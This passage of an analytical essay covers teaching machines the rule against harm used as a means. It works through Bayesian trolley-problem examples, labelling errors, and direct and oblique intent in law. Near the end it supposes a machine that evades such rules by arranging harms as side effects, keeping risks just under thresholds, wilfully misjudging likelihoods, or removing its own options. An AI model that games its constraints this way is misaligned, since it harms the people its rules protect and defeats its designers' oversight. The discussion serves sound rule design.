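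Participants thought a norm less likely to exist after someone broke it, and more likely again after a bystander objected. Models that included both norms and desires predicted these judgments better than models that included only one. But the norms concerned visible acts, such as returning a tray or dropping litter. To learn "no harm as a means", a machine would also need a label showing whether the harm was an intended means or a side effect.

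Suppose a machine has correct labels and watches 20 episodes, each with a different person at a switch and five people on the main track. The switch leads to a side track in 10 episodes and to a loop in the other 10. The people at the switch throw it in 8 of the side-track episodes and 1 of the loop episodes. The machine considers three rules and assumes that people want to save as many lives as their rule allows, but do the opposite 10% of the time.

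| Rule | Side track | Loop track | Episodes that fit | Episodes that don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm as a means | Throw | Leave | 8 + 9 = 17 | 3 |
| No harm | Leave | Leave | 2 + 9 = 11 | 9 |
| No rule | Throw | Throw | 8 + 1 = 9 | 11 |

Each episode multiplies a rule's likelihood by 0.9 if it fits the rule and by 0.1 if it doesn't. A rule that fits one more episode than another therefore has nine times the likelihood. "No harm as a means" fits six more episodes than "no harm", so its likelihood is 9⁶, or 531,441, times as high. It fits eight more than "no rule", which makes its likelihood 9⁸, or about 43 million, times as high.

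These ratios assume that the episodes are independent, which would be false if one person had made most of the choices. Episodes in which the demonstrator left the switch alone also need a label. With no throw to explain, that label has to describe whether the harm would have been a means or a side effect if an ordinary rescuer had thrown the switch.

The machine's 17 episodes don't yet show whether people object to using someone as a means or only to throwing switches on loops, since both rules fit them. The Man-in-Front case would distinguish the two rules. If people threw the switch in 8 of 10 Man-in-Front episodes, the odds favoring "no harm as a means" over "never throw a switch on a loop" would increase by a further factor of 9⁶.

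In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) uses feedback instead of demonstrations to teach a simulated agent moral rules. The agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge, where it may knock people into dangerous water. If it ignores someone who is drowning, a simulated judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue. The agent then adds a rule that when a person is in the water, it has a duty to rescue them. It can also learn which duty takes priority when it can't fulfil two at once.

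These rules refer to facts such as whether somebody is on the bridge or in the water. Those facts are the same whether the agent knocks someone off the bridge while hurrying to a rescue or pushes them in to give the drowning person something to hold on to. To learn to treat these cases differently, the agent would also need information about whether the harm would be a means to the rescue.

None of these systems learns a rule that depends on intention from start to finish. Dargasz's agent learns rules from facts about the scene. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's checker applies a rule about means, but someone has to supply the intentions. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues infer intentions but don't use them to teach a machine a rule about means.

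### When the labels are wrong

Because the labels are inferred, some will be wrong. Suppose the observer mislabels three of the eight side-track throws as harm used as a means, perhaps by treating "the trolley turns" and "the man dies" as one event. Three people who followed the rule now seem to have broken it, so "no harm as a means" fits only 14 episodes. "No harm" and "no rule" don't depend on the label, so they still fit 11 and 9. The margin in favor of "no harm as a means" falls to 729 to 1 (9³) over "no harm" and 59,049 to 1 (9⁵) over "no rule".

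The machine would still learn the right rule, but with six errors of this kind it couldn't choose between "no harm as a means" and "no harm". With seven, it would choose "no harm" and wouldn't throw the switch even in the side-track case, where most of the people it had observed threw it.

Errors can also make the evidence for a rule look stronger than it is. In the side-track case, two people left the switch alone, which counts against the rule "no harm as a means". If the observer mislabels only those two episodes as cases where the harm would have been a means, they count in the rule's favour, and it fits 19 episodes instead of 17.

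Some errors are likely to be systematic. If the people who labelled the episodes were asked whether the agent hit the man *intentionally*, they may have said yes even when the agent only foresaw the harm, as people did with Knobe's chairman. Adding more episodes labelled in the same way won't correct this.

The machine can reduce the effect of random errors by taking into account the probability that each label is right. If that probability is 80%, the probability of a throw in an episode labelled "side effect" under "no harm as a means" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, instead of 0.9. With the three mislabelled throws, "no harm as a means" then beats "no harm" by about 14,500 to 1 instead of 729 to 1, because each apparent violation might be a labelling error. If all the labels are correct, the margin falls only from 531,441 to 1 to about 335,000 to 1.

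### Direct and oblique intent

How a rule should use even an accurate label depends on which kind of intention the rule covers. A person *directly* intends a result if they aim at it, and *obliquely* intends a side effect if they act while nearly certain that it will follow. In England and Wales, a jury may find the intention needed for murder if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have partly adopted, makes a similar distinction between acting *purposely* and acting *knowingly*.

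*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) lists twelve requirements based mainly on English and American law. The table compares some of them with the counterfactual test.

| Requirement | Example | Does the counterfactual test meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| An aimed-at result need only be foreseeable, not likely | An assassin fires from very far away | Yes |
| A necessary means counts as directly intended | A man bribes a mayor to expose corruption | Yes |
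| The agent's own beliefs are what matter | A bomber doesn't know that the bomb is fake | Yes, if the model uses those beliefs |
| Intention doesn't depend on success | A bomb fails to explode | Yes |
| Future results require a commitment to act | An agent plans to throw a second switch | Only if we treat the plan as one decision |
| Near-certain side effects can be obliquely intended | A bomb on a plane kills the passengers | No |

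Ward and colleagues explicitly limit their definition to direct intent. Ashton thinks this leaves out the more likely danger, because an algorithm that pursues one goal without common sense may cause more harm through side effects than by aiming at harm.

The main example in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* is a plane owner who plants a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. In the paper, the payout is worth 100 to him and going shopping instead is worth 1. If we give the passengers' deaths a value of −10, planting the bomb is worth 90. If the passengers would die either way, shopping is worth −9, so he would still plant the bomb. If he would get the payout either way, shopping is worth 101, so he wouldn't. Only the guaranteed payout changes his choice, so he intends to collect the money but not to kill the passengers, as he claims.

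Ashton adds a definition of oblique intent to the counterfactual test. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it directly intends some other outcome and at least one of these probabilities is above a threshold C:

1. P(side effect | action)
2. P(side effect | action, intended outcome)

The second probability covers an unreliable bomb. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, but they are certain to die if the owner gets his payout. Without this condition, he could avoid a finding of oblique intent by using a less reliable bomb. The Model Penal Code's definition of "knowingly" has this weakness because it requires the person's conduct to be practically certain to cause the result.

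Neither probability depends on how much the agent values the side effect. An observer can therefore identify oblique intent from a causal model without inferring that value, but must know what the agent was aiming at to check the second condition.

For the trolley cases, however, this standard is too broad. In the side-track case, the rescuer is certain that the man will die and so obliquely intends his death. A rule against harm the agent intends directly or obliquely would forbid throwing the switch in both cases. In the learning example, it would make the same predictions as "no harm", which lost by a factor of 9⁶.

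Ashton discusses an exception, proposed by the legal scholar J. C. Smith, for an agent who is trying to prevent the same result that the action risks causing. For example, a father throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the fire would kill the child. The exception doesn't excuse the rescuer who throws the switch, because the rescuer is trying to prevent five other deaths rather than the one the switch causes. A rule that permits throwing the switch on the side track must therefore either exclude oblique intent or allow a defence based on the lives saved.

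The choice also affects whose intention counts. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) applies oblique intent to developers. The designers of Replika, a chatbot companion, might directly intend to give users an artificial friend and indirectly intend to hold their attention for long periods. The article's version of oblique intent covers likely consequences that designers understand, a looser standard than near certainty. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law has always used intent to assign blame and manage risk, not simply to report what is in someone's mind. If so, a court could use one standard for a machine's choice of action and another for a company's decision to release the machine.

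### Arranging harms as side effects

A rule that excuses side effects may lead a machine to look for plans in which the harm is a side effect. Suppose a machine at the loop can put a boulder behind the man, which lowers the plan's value by 0.2. Throwing the switch is then worth 5 − 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 3.7. Throwing it without the boulder is worth 3.9, but the rule forbids that, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the rule permits the plan with the boulder, the machine will choose it, and the man will still die.

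Whether the rule permits it depends on how the machine identifies means. If we delete the collision, the boulder stops the trolley and the five still live, so hitting the man looks like a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test gives the same result. If we instead guarantee the collision, the man's body stops the trolley without a throw or a boulder. Doing nothing is then worth 4, so hitting him counts as intended.

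The second answer is better here because the trolley reaches the man first and his body stops it, so the backup boulder is never used. If the man were too light to stop the trolley, the boulder would stop it, and both tests would classify hitting him as a side effect. A designer who expects a machine to search for loopholes should therefore run both tests and look closely at any plan for which they give different results.

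Defenders of double effect can reply that the doctrine also requires the benefit to be proportionate to the harm. The boulder plan still passes, since it saves five people and kills one. The bomb on the plane fails if somebody other than the owner sets the weights, but by his own weights it is worth 90, far above the threshold of 0.5 that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used. A machine that judges proportionality by its own reward function can therefore permit any harm to which that function gives little weight.

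Another reply is to hold the agent responsible for near-certain side effects. The table shows how this works if each life counts for 1 and the insurance money doesn't count as a benefit.

| Case | Directly intended? | Near-certain side effect? | Do the benefits outweigh the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuer, side track | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rescuer, loop track | Yes | No, the hit is a means | Yes |
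| Plane owner | No | Yes | No |
| Plane owner, unreliable bomb | No | Yes, if he gets the payout | No |

A rule could forbid every harm that the agent directly intends, and forbid near-certain harmful side effects unless the benefits outweigh them. It would permit throwing the switch on the side track and forbid the other three actions. For less certain harms, the designer would need a second rule against *recklessness*, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. Otherwise a machine could comply by keeping the probability of a harmful side effect just below the threshold.

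Ashton suggests that a machine might also avoid being labelled as intending a result by misjudging how likely that result is. When people deliberately avoid finding something out, courts sometimes treat this *wilful blindness* as knowledge. To apply this to a machine, an investigator would compare its predictions with those of an independent model and check whether it had passed up easy chances to learn more.

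Ashton also imagines an algorithm that reduces its own future options to one, because an agent can't intend an action if it had no alternative. Suppose a delivery robot disables its brakes at the top of a hill to save time, then hits somebody at the bottom. It had no other option at the moment of the collision, but it did at the top of the hill, so the test for intention should start with the decision to disable the brakes.
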